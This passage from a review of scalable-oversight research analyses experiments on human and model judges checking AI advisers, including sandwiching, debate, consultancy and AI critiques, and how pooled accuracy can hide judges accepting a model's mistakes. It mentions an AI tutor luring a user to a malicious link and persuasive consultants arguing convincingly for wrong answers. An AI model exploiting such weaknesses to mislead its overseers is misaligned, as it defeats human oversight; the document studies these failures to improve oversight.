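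Showing raters evidence may preserve more of the benefit of voting than showing them suggested answers. When Jain and colleagues repeated their evidence display with more ratings per sentence, individual raters scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences and the majority label scored 84.5%. But the two experiments used different tasks and different numbers of raters, so their results don't establish this. Researchers could test it by reporting G and L for majority labels as well as individual ones.

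Another approach is to divide the work so that people never see the AI's overall answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones. People answered the ones it wasn't confident about, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on the questions the model had originally got right and rose by 1.2 points on those it had got wrong, but neither change was significant.

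The researchers take the lack of a gap between the two groups as a sign that people relied on the AI less. But a method that helps no one can produce the same pattern. The final answers to all 17 questions about deceptive behaviour were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click on a malicious link, but the model divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, so nobody had to consider whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Since the model wrote the final answers, these results measure the whole procedure rather than human judgment.

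### Default judgments in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports the most favourable results of the four. A court can give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, which is common in cases about unpaid debts. Court staff are supposed to check that the company claiming the money has met the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that reads the case files, which average about 55 pages, and recommends whether each of seven requirements is met. It supports each recommendation with quotations or tables that the reviewer can open in the original document.

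The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant after 80 minutes of training. Students completed 204 case reviews in each condition. Averaged over the seven requirements, unassisted students were right 88.4% of the time and assisted students 93.7%, an increase of 5.3 points (p = 0.0001). Assisted students also took about a quarter less time. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time, so assisted students did slightly better than if they had always deferred to it. The researchers note that they haven't shown this difference to be statistically significant.

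The researchers also compared the two groups of students separately on cases where the assistant's recommendation was right and cases where it was wrong. When it was wrong, assisted students answered correctly somewhat less often than unassisted students. The researchers concluded that the gains outweighed the losses, which is true but already follows from the rise in pooled accuracy.

The size of L is unclear because the text gives no percentages for the two groups. The assistant's published accuracies imply that it was wrong in about 104 of 1,428 decisions. The researchers describe the differences on these decisions as small, only a few cases per requirement. But if assisted students missed one more of the assistant's mistakes on each of the seven requirements, L would be almost seven points, and if they missed two more on each, it would be over 13. The overall improvement of 5.3 points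 could have come from a G of 5.7 and an L of zero, or from a G of 7.3 and an L of 20.

The quotations may explain why the students did well. The assistant helped most with requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment or the balance of the debt. Errors on these requirements fell by roughly half or more. A student can check a quoted date in seconds but may need minutes to find it. These results fit those of the fact-checking experiments, but the researchers didn't test the recommendations without the quotations, so they can't say how much the quotations contributed.

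It is harder to say whether court staff would benefit in the same way. Many of the unassisted students' mistakes were false alarms. When they rejected a filing because of the stated balance, they were right only 30% of the time, compared with 57% for assisted students. The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem of approving defective requests. It granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although the researchers found serious defects in six. Its staff also have about four minutes per case, whereas the students had up to ten.

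For a court that approves nearly everything, the assistant's recommendations matter most when they wrongly mark a requirement as satisfied. The experiment contains few of these cases, as only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect serious enough to prevent a judgment. Students rejected eight of them without the assistant and nine with it. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which could include enough defective filings to measure how often staff approve one because the assistant missed the defect.

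## Answering questions with a chatbot that is usually right

Judges with a chatbot can do more than read a finished explanation: they can ask for background facts, have the chatbot defend an answer, or start a new conversation to see whether it contradicts itself. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people using a chatbot this way did much better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and suggests that people may have achieved some of this improvement without checking the model's answers. It also reports two further experiments, in which people with a chatbot did no better than the chatbot alone.

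### The 2022 experiment

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to hold helpful conversations. Participants used it on the four-option questions mentioned earlier, which were exam questions from MMLU and short-story questions from QuALITY. They didn't have time to read the stories in full, but the model had the whole text.

Five people worked on each question set. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too high without the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model. The other four in each group answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

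| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The combined votes gave more weight to confident participants. The 36-point improvement that Bowman and colleagues highlight is the gap between the two combined votes on QuALITY. Individuals gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY.

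The paper doesn't split any of these results by whether the model was right. The assisted and unassisted conditions used different questions, but the researchers drew both samples at random. They could therefore still compare assisted accuracy on the model's mistakes in one sample with unassisted accuracy on its mistakes in the other. The model got about 43% of MMLU questions wrong, so each sample should contain many of these mistakes. The estimate of L would be noisier than if both conditions had used the same questions, because the questions the model got wrong might happen to be harder in one sample than in the other.

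The averages do set a minimum for one missing figure, participants' accuracy on questions the model got wrong. To reach 75.4% on MMLU, participants must have been right on at least about 43% of those questions, even if they were right on every question the model could answer alone. The minimum for QuALITY is also about 43%. So participants didn't just copy the model's default answers. L remains unknown because they might have scored more or less than 43% on those questions without the model.

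Some features of the design probably made the results look better than they would in real oversight. Bowman and colleagues left out the two people who had the most correct answers that assistance could have made wrong, and they acknowledge that this made it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which overseers in practice wouldn't. This feedback let participants work out when to trust the model, and they came to rely on its facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

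Participants became more confident when they used the model, sometimes without good reason. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was wrong on about 16 of those 84. The vote made 22 mistakes in total, so a supervisor who rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed most of them.

One published example shows how careful questioning can fail. The participant had to say which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. They asked the model about the options in separate conversations, which several participants had found useful for exposing inconsistencies. In one conversation, the model wrongly named democratic leadership as the most productive, and in another it wrongly ruled out authoritarian leadership, the correct answer. The participant chose democratic leadership. Restarting the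 conversation can reveal when a model changes its answer, but here the model made much the same mistake each time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* points out that people could do well on MMLU simply by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much participants could gain by copying the model when they don't know the answer. Suppose they knew the answers to 42.9% of the questions and guessed at random among four options on the other 57.1%. They would score 42.9 + 57.1 × 0.25 = 57.2%, the same as the unassisted participants. Now suppose they copy the model instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too. Their score rises to 42.9 + 57.1 × 0.572 = 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that the real participants scored.

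The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. Hard questions are often hard for both people and the model, which would lower the result. Asking the model to reason step by step would raise it. But the calculation shows that the strategy could produce a gain of about the right size, and it also gives separate results for when the model is right and when it is wrong.

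| MMLU questions | People alone | Answer or defer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (57.2%) | 57.2% | 100% | G = 42.8 points |
| Model wrong (42.8%) | 57.2% | 42.9% | L = 14.3 points |
| All questions | 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 points up |

People using this strategy beat the model because they know some answers that it doesn't. They correct some of its mistakes without noticing, since they never look at its answer to a question they can answer themselves. On the other questions, they accept every mistake it makes. In this example, they accept 57% of the model's errors overall, and L is positive because they give up the lucky guesses they would otherwise have made. The published averages are therefore compatible with a loss of 14 points on the questions the model got wrong, though they don't show that one occurred.

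The advantage disappears if the model knows everything the person knows, because the strategy would then score 57.2% with the same overall accuracies, the same as the model. The researchers expect the advantage to shrink as models learn more facts, which makes the strategy a poor basis for supervising models more capable than their overseers. A judge who can recognise a bad argument or a false citation on an unfamiliar subject might still be useful, but a high pooled score on MMLU can't show whether participants had that ability.

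### Evidence from the length of conversations

*Confirmation bias* looks for signs of the strategy by counting how many messages participants sent to the model before answering. Bowman's team supplied the conversations, which came from the original experiment and an unpublished replication with a stronger model.

| | Before correct answers | Before wrong answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 messages | 5.60 messages | 0.013 |
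| MMLU, replication | 3.61 messages | 5.80 messages | below 0.001 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 messages | 4.54 messages | 0.968 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 messages | 4.59 messages | 0.159 |

On MMLU, participants did best when they sent no messages, and each additional message was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. This fits the answer-or-defer strategy, because people who know the answer don't need the model and those who defer to it need to ask only once.

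The link between longer conversations and wrong answers also has other possible explanations. Difficult questions lead people to ask more and to make more mistakes, so long conversations could go with wrong answers even if every extra message helped. The tests also treat 399 conversations as independent, although they came from only four people. One participant who was both knowledgeable and brief could have produced much of the pattern in the original data. Participants who simply answered or deferred would have sent at most one or two messages, but the average before a correct answer was more than four, so this strategy explains at most some of the answers. The researchers say only that it "may explain some of the observed performance gains".

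They think QuALITY shows no such pattern because participants couldn't read the whole story and so had little knowledge of their own. That seems slightly too strong, since people alone scored 48.6%, almost twice the score expected from random guessing. The same calculation for QuALITY gives an answer-or-defer score of 72.0%, a few points below the 76.8% that participants achieved. According to their notes, participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, which may explain the difference. This is a real check on the model, similar to the use of source material that helped people in the fact-checking experiments.

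Splitting the results by whether the model was right would be a more direct test. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides suitable data on 396 MMLU questions, with answers from people alone, from two models alone, and from people who talked to one of the models. It found that a model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict people's accuracy when they used it. Researchers could calculate G and L from this dataset, which includes 7,336 conversations.

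### Questions that participants couldn't answer alone

The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* used questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, so that deferring selectively would be of little use. Each of 192 online workers answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and they received the cross-examination tips that Bowman's participants had found helpful. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

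Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%, which is significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the model (p = 0.007). Their own knowledge was a poor reason to overrule the model, since their first answers were right only 60% of the time on questions where they said they were doing more than guessing.

The published numbers also allow a rough split of the final answers by whether the model was right. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong beforehand, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly. To reach 71% overall, participants must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. The paper doesn't split the first answers this way, but if they were 55% accurate on both kinds of question, G was about 27 points and L about 18. That assumption is plausible because participants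 began with almost no preference for the model's answer.

Even the 37.5% overstates how often people caught the model's mistakes. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model had changed its answer and supported the correct one. Some other participants knew the answer, clicked the wrong option by accident or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

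Participants who read the two opposing arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. But on the questions that the model got wrong, participants who had read the arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001).

The paper shows those accuracies only in a chart, but the size of the effect can be roughly estimated from the other figures. With about 96 people in each group and 72 correct answers in total, such a low p-value requires a gap of about 22 points, for example 49% against 26%. That gap on a quarter of the questions would add between five and six points to overall accuracy. The actual difference was about four points, so reading the arguments may have lowered accuracy by about two points where the model was right. In this experiment, the pooled comparison probably hid a benefit where the model was wrong.

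The finding needs replication because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer overall, so the arguments may have made them less willing to follow the model in general, rather than better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers had planned to test whether the arguments widened the difference between how far people moved towards right and wrong answers, and they found no significant effect (p = 0.48).

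All participants, with or without the arguments, trusted the model somewhat more when it was right. On average, someone who started at 50% would have become about 82% sure of the model's answer when it was right and 69% sure when it was wrong. Most people still sided with the model even when it was wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, people had more time and could search the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on similar subjects over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. They all read the same answer to each question, written in advance by GPT-4, so this time the model could not change its position during a conversation. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

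Participants stated how likely they thought each option was before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about twenty minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating to check its answer.

Participants who received the suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). Both groups did slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the chatbot. The published standard deviations imply that the effect of the suggestions was between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of one, so any overall benefit was very small.

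Individual scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of only four points in the group without suggestions. If all participants had always deferred, they would all have scored exactly 75%, so the narrow spread suggests that many of them almost always deferred.

A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may help weaker participants and hold back stronger ones. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters hadn't assigned them to the group at random.

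The unassisted average comes from so few people that it could easily be off by eight or nine points. If it is accurate, seeing GPT-4's answers made almost no difference to overall accuracy, and L is roughly three times G because GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong.

The paper again shows participants' accuracy separately for GPT-4's right and wrong answers only in a chart, but it does state that the suggested questions made no significant difference when GPT-4 was wrong. An overall score of 74% could mean that participants were right on 90% of the questions GPT-4 got right and 26% of those it got wrong. It could also mean 85% and 41%, which would make them considerably better at catching errors.

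Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. By the end, their odds had shifted about twice as much towards its right answers as towards its wrong ones. The suggested questions weakened the shift towards right answers without reducing the shift towards wrong ones.

Many participants said they became surer that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The experiment doesn't fully rule out a simpler explanation. The questions were difficult, and when GPT-4 was wrong, a web search may have led non-experts to the same wrong answer whether or not they had already seen it. Comparing how confidence changed during research for people with and without GPT-4's answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

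The suggested questions were also not very good. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better suggestions might have helped more.

In the second of the experiment's two waves, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, but participants still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research. In the first wave, the group with suggested questions did slightly worse than the other group (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). This difference disappeared in the second wave, but the researchers had changed the instructions as well as the pay, and only 39 people took part.

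The researchers caution that their results apply only to simple forms of assistance and two-option questions, and that expert judges might find the model's answers easier to evaluate. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably answer more of these questions correctly. That would raise the accuracy judges could reach by always deferring to the model and leave fewer errors for them to catch. *Confirmation bias* recommends comparing new oversight methods with open consultancy. When the paper appeared in 2026, its authors knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

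## Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the method should work if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which has only one adviser, to measure what the second adviser adds. Judges' pooled accuracy is usually higher with debate, but this depends partly on how often researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer.

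### Consultants with an even chance of being right

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the 2023 paper that established the consultancy baseline, gives two reasons for having the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time. First, every debate has one debater arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so an even split gives judges the same starting odds in both conditions. Second, the even split imitates the bad case of RLHF in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones.

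An even split between right and wrong consultants also oversamples the wrong ones, so judges' accuracy with them can be estimated more precisely. With 200 consultancies and judges who are right about half the time, the 95% margin of error on their accuracy is about ±10 points for each side. If consultants were right 90% of the time, the margin for the wrong ones would be about ±22 points. The even split also gives both sides equal weight in the pooled figure.

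The drawback is that the pooled figure describes an adviser that is right only half the time. This matters in the 2023 experiment, in which nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges on questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

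The researchers also ran consultancies with GPT-4 and sorted both the human and GPT-4 consultancies by the side the consultant argued. The 88% figure below is an estimate that assumes human consultants argued each side equally often.

| Consultant | Argued the right side | Argued the wrong side | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% |

Judges were more accurate overall with GPT-4 as the consultant (87%) than with people (74%), though the difference could be due to chance because GPT-4 took part in only 76 consultancies. The advantage came from catching GPT-4's lies. When the consultant told the truth, judges did worse with GPT-4 than with people. The researchers suggest that a clumsy lie is a strong clue, whereas a judge who finds no lie may still doubt an honest consultant. A judge's success against such a poor liar is weak evidence of how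 the same judge would do against a good one.

Judges started with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, their first estimate for each option was between 45% and 55%, so their unassisted accuracy must have been close to 50%. Compared with that baseline, even human consultants who argued for the wrong answer helped, with an L of about −10 points. The judges knew that any consultant might be lying, and the quotations gave them some real evidence.

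### When consultancy overtakes debate

The human results can be used to work out what would happen with a more reliable adviser. Suppose judges keep scoring 88% when the consultant is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the consultant is right on a share p of the questions, pooled accuracy in consultancy is

88 × p + 60 × (1 − p) = 60 + 28 × p

Suppose also that judges stay at 84% in debate, whatever the adviser's accuracy.

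| Adviser's accuracy | Consultancy | Debate | Always deferring to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 84% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 87% | 84% | 95% |

Consultancy overtakes debate in pooled accuracy once the adviser is right about 86% of the time, but debate would still catch more mistakes. An adviser that is right 95% of the time gets 50 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Judges would accept 20 of those wrong answers after a consultancy and only 8 after a debate. Consultancy still has the higher pooled accuracy because judges reject fewer of the 950 right answers. At that accuracy, judges would score higher by copying the adviser than by using either method.

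Real judges would probably trust a more reliable adviser more, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. But a result from consultants that are right half the time can't show which method would have higher pooled accuracy with an adviser that is usually right.

### More persuasive consultants

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI advisers throughout and varied how persuasive they were. The questions were again about stories that the judge couldn't read, and software marked which of the advisers' quotations came from the text.

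| Judges | Unassisted | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers plot results by the consultant's side and attribute the human judges' lower accuracy in consultancy to the wrong consultants. The pooled figures also limit what the two accuracies can be, since each side makes up half of the total. Judges averaged 78%, so they must have scored at least 56% with wrong consultants, even if they were always correct with right ones. Unassisted judges scored 60%, so L is at most about four points.

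The model judges could have done much worse with wrong consultants and still shown the same six-point rise in pooled accuracy. Their accuracies with right and wrong consultants must add up to 108%, so a judge that agreed with right consultants 90% of the time would have caught only 18% of the wrong ones, and L would have been 30 points.

To make an adviser more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model to choose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Stronger debaters made model judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that their models had already learned in training to argue well for right answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

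More persuasive arguments can raise or lower pooled accuracy under the pooling formula, depending on how often consultants are right. Suppose they raise judges' agreement with right consultants by 2 percentage points and with wrong ones by 10. Pooled accuracy then falls by 4 points if consultants are right half the time, but rises by 0.8 points if they are right 90% of the time. A developer who looked only at pooled accuracy in the 90% case would choose the more persuasive consultant, although judges would accept more of its mistakes. This problem is easier to detect in experiments that assign sides to consultants than in those with a natural mix.

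Taking the majority verdict from several GPT-4-Turbo judgments of the same transcript raised accuracy by four points for debate but didn't help consultancy, where accuracy fell by up to half a point. Longer consultations helped the model judges, because wrong consultants became less persuasive as the number of rounds increased. Without the quotation checker, advisers on the wrong side could lie more easily in both methods, and judges were less accurate.

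### A split by side and by the judge's beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides enough detail to calculate G and L for consultancy. In the study, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true before and after questioning GPT-4o, which acted as either a single consultant or two debaters. Half of the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

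The researchers publish the consultancy results broken down by the consultant's side and whether the judge's first answer was right. The figures below add these groups together and use the judges' first answers as the baseline.

| Judges | Right consultant, before and after | G | Wrong consultant, before and after | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.9% → 83.9% | 22.0 points | 60.9% → 37.4% | 23.5 points |
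| Mainstream | 63.0% → 86.1% | 23.1 points | 63.9% → 28.6% | 35.3 points |
| Sceptical | 60.9% → 81.8% | 20.9 points | 57.7% → 46.8% | 10.8 points |

The pooled fall of 1.4 points is the net result of two opposite changes of more than 20 points each. Consultants moved judges by about the same amount whether they were right or wrong, so the judges ended up no better at telling good advice from bad. The margins of error on the overall G and L would be about seven points if the sessions were independent, but they are probably somewhat wider because each person judged several claims.

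In consultancy, pooled accuracy fell by 7.5 points for judges with mainstream beliefs but rose by 5.0 points for sceptical judges. Both groups gained about equally from right consultants, so almost all of the difference comes from the wrong ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although each group had only 34 people.

The researchers also compare consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and consultants who disagreed. When the consultant disagreed, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% before consultancy to 58.7% after it. The researchers suggest that disagreement often makes judges resist, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. Judges switched to the disagreeing consultant's answer in about 60% of sessions. They abandoned 75% of their wrong answers when the consultant was right, and 51% of their right answers when it was wrong, giving an RAIR of 0.75 and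 an RSR of 0.49.

Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, about 14 points below their accuracy with a right consultant and 33 points above their accuracy with a wrong one. If both consultancy accuracies stayed the same, judges would be more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. That threshold was 86% in the 2023 experiment, and it is lower here mainly because debate was less effective.

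### Correcting judges who start out wrong

Overall accuracy before and after a debate can also hide opposite effects on people who start with correct beliefs and people who start with mistaken ones, so Carro and colleagues recruited both. In their October 2026 study, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% for those who questioned a consultant.

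The study's 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and the percentages imply that about 92 were in this debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the difference between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started unusually low compared with the study-wide average of 48.5% before reading anything, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean.

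Other results in the study make a real benefit from debate more likely. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it with each other. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and before they discussed it, but this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate seems to have helped people, but the data don't show precisely how much, or that it helped more than consultancy.

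The headline figures for human judges combine both belief groups. For language model judges, the researchers also report results by belief, which they set by instructing the model to hold a correct or mistaken view of the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, pooling the results again hides most of what happened.

| Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
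|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Mistaken | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |
| Both | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48% |

Debate slightly strengthened the judge's initial belief, whether it was right or wrong. Consultancy weakened it in both cases, as expected if the judge was open to persuasion and half the consultants disagreed with the judge. Judges that began with correct beliefs averaged 75% with consultancy. If right consultants did not lower these judges' scores, the judges must have scored between 50% and 58% with wrong consultants, which would make L at least 34 points for them.

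The pattern varies by model. When judges started with mistaken beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions told judges to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Some of these differences may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

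### Checking a model's own answer

None of the results so far are separated by which answer the adviser would have given if it had not been assigned a side. This matters because a developer would normally use oversight to decide whether to accept an answer the model chose itself. Kenton and colleagues tested this with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the adviser and four language models as judges, using questions on reading comprehension, knowledge, mathematics, logic and images.

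When the researchers assigned sides evenly, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on reading tasks, other text questions and image questions. This changed in the cases where the adviser argued for its own answer, which was right 88% of the time on reading tasks, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on the image questions. On reading tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer. On the other text questions and the image questions, the most accurate judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

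Splitting the results by whether the model's answer was right explains the reversal. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the adviser's choice whether it was right or wrong (the exact rates appear in a chart). If, for example, judges accepted 90% of the adviser's answers in both cases, and 84% of the answers were right, they would score 77%. They would catch only a tenth of the adviser's mistakes and score lower than the 84% they would get by accepting every answer.

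Judges were somewhat less accurate in open debate than in consultancy when the model was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. The model was right on 88% of reading questions, so each point of accuracy lost on those questions offset more than seven points gained on the questions it got wrong. Pooled accuracy was therefore higher in consultancy, even though debate was better at exposing errors.

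The results for questions the model got wrong come from a fairly small sample. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, so the model's error rates imply about 46 mistakes on reading tasks, 102 on the other text questions and 37 on images. Using four judges didn't increase those numbers. The researchers also reused conversations with assigned sides, so the model was still arguing for a side because it had been instructed to.

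The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a setup closer to how a developer might use debate in training. One model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its solution without a critic. The judge's verdicts could serve as reward labels in training, marking which of the model's answers were good.

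The researchers used macro-F1 because a judge can get a high pooled accuracy by always approving. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the judge's approvals that are right with the share of correct solutions it approves. The F1 score for incorrect solutions does the same for rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

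Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. It made no difference for the other two. The researchers also split the verdicts by whether the solution was correct. For the three pairs that improved, the result was close to ideal for oversight, because debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points and barely changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones.

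It is unclear how large this improvement was on the wrong solutions alone. The F1 score for incorrect solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, but if the rate of rejecting correct solutions stayed the same, a ten-point drop in the share of wrong solutions approved could raise it by at most 18. The published rates may therefore be shares of all verdicts. If so, the drop among wrong solutions was at least twice as large, because well under half of the solutions were wrong. Papers that report such rates need to state the denominator.

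In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critics were no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, one judge verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% of cases and otherwise summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

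### Whether hearing both sides is enough

Someone might argue that debate results don't need to be split by whether the assistant was right. A judge in a debate always hears a case for the right answer and a case for the wrong one, so no group of judges receives only bad advice. Judges also can't succeed or fail just by deferring to the AI, because its two copies disagree.

This argument works well when researchers assign the sides and want to know how well judges choose between a right answer and a wrong one. It works less well when a developer uses debate to check a model's own answer. The judge then has to either accept a right answer or catch a wrong one, and judges may be much better at the first task. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and judges score 90% on its right answers and 30% on its mistakes. Their pooled accuracy would be 84%, the same as in the 2023 experiment, but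 they would miss 70% of the model's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues found that even in open debate, judges were more accurate when the model's own answer was right, although the gap was smaller than in consultancy. Part of the gap may exist because the questions the model gets wrong are harder, but another likely reason is that both debaters are copies of the same model. If the model misunderstands a question, the copy that has to defend the right answer may not know the best argument for it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, weak arguments from the debater defending the right answer were the most common reason for human judges' mistakes.

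The judge in a debate may not hear both sides. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could agree with the solution it reviewed, and most of its errors were approvals of wrong solutions. When that happened, both advisers told the judge that a wrong solution was right. A developer could force the critic to object every time, but the critic would then have to invent faults in correct solutions. Debates between two fixed answers have a different problem, because outside the laboratory both answers may be wrong.

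Earlier experiments don't settle whether reading arguments for both answers helps when the model is wrong. It seemed to help in *Confirmation bias* but not in Jain and colleagues' study.

Researchers should split debate results by whether the model's own answer was right, and include an unassisted baseline for each group. This takes little extra work because they can sort debates they have already collected. If they also ran consultancies on both sides of each question, they can compare the two methods separately on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. They can then calculate which method would have the higher pooled accuracy at the model's real error rate.

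## AI-written critiques

Under the classification rules given earlier, a critic is wrong about an answer if it misses a real flaw or invents one.

The best-known studies of critiques mainly count the flaws that people find with and without a critic. A count of real flaws leaves out sound answers, so it can't show how often judges reject good work because of an invented flaw. It also can't show whether judges only skim an answer after the critic reports no problems, and so miss flaws they would have found alone. The total can still go up if the critic points out more flaws than judges miss in this way.

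### A worked example with 200 answers

Suppose judges must approve or reject 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones. The critic finds the flaw in 80 of the flawed answers and invents a flaw in 30 of the sound ones.

| Answers | What the critic does | Right verdicts without the critic | Right verdicts with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 flawed | Identifies the flaw | 40 | 70 |
| 20 flawed | Misses the flaw | 10 | 6 |
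| 30 sound | Invents a flaw | 27 | 15 |
| 70 sound | Finds no fault | 63 | 67 |
| All 200 | | 140 (70%) | 158 (79%) |

Pooled accuracy rises by nine points, and the assisted judges beat the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the critic. On the 150 answers where the critic is right, judge accuracy rises from 69% to 91%. On the 50 where it is wrong, judge accuracy falls from 74% to 42%, so L is 32 points.

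A study that counted only the flaws judges caught would report 76 with the critic and 50 without it, an improvement of about half. It would omit that judges also rejected 18 sound answers with the critic, instead of 10. Splitting the answers only into flawed and sound would still combine the 80 flawed answers where the critic helped with the 20 where judges became less careful.

The result also depends on how many answers are flawed. The critic raises judges' accuracy on flawed answers from 50% to 76% but lowers it on sound answers from 90% to 82%. If only 10% of the answers were flawed, the critic would lower pooled accuracy from 86% to 81.4%. With these judges and this critic, assistance raises pooled accuracy only if more than about 24% of the answers are flawed.

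### Finding flaws in summaries

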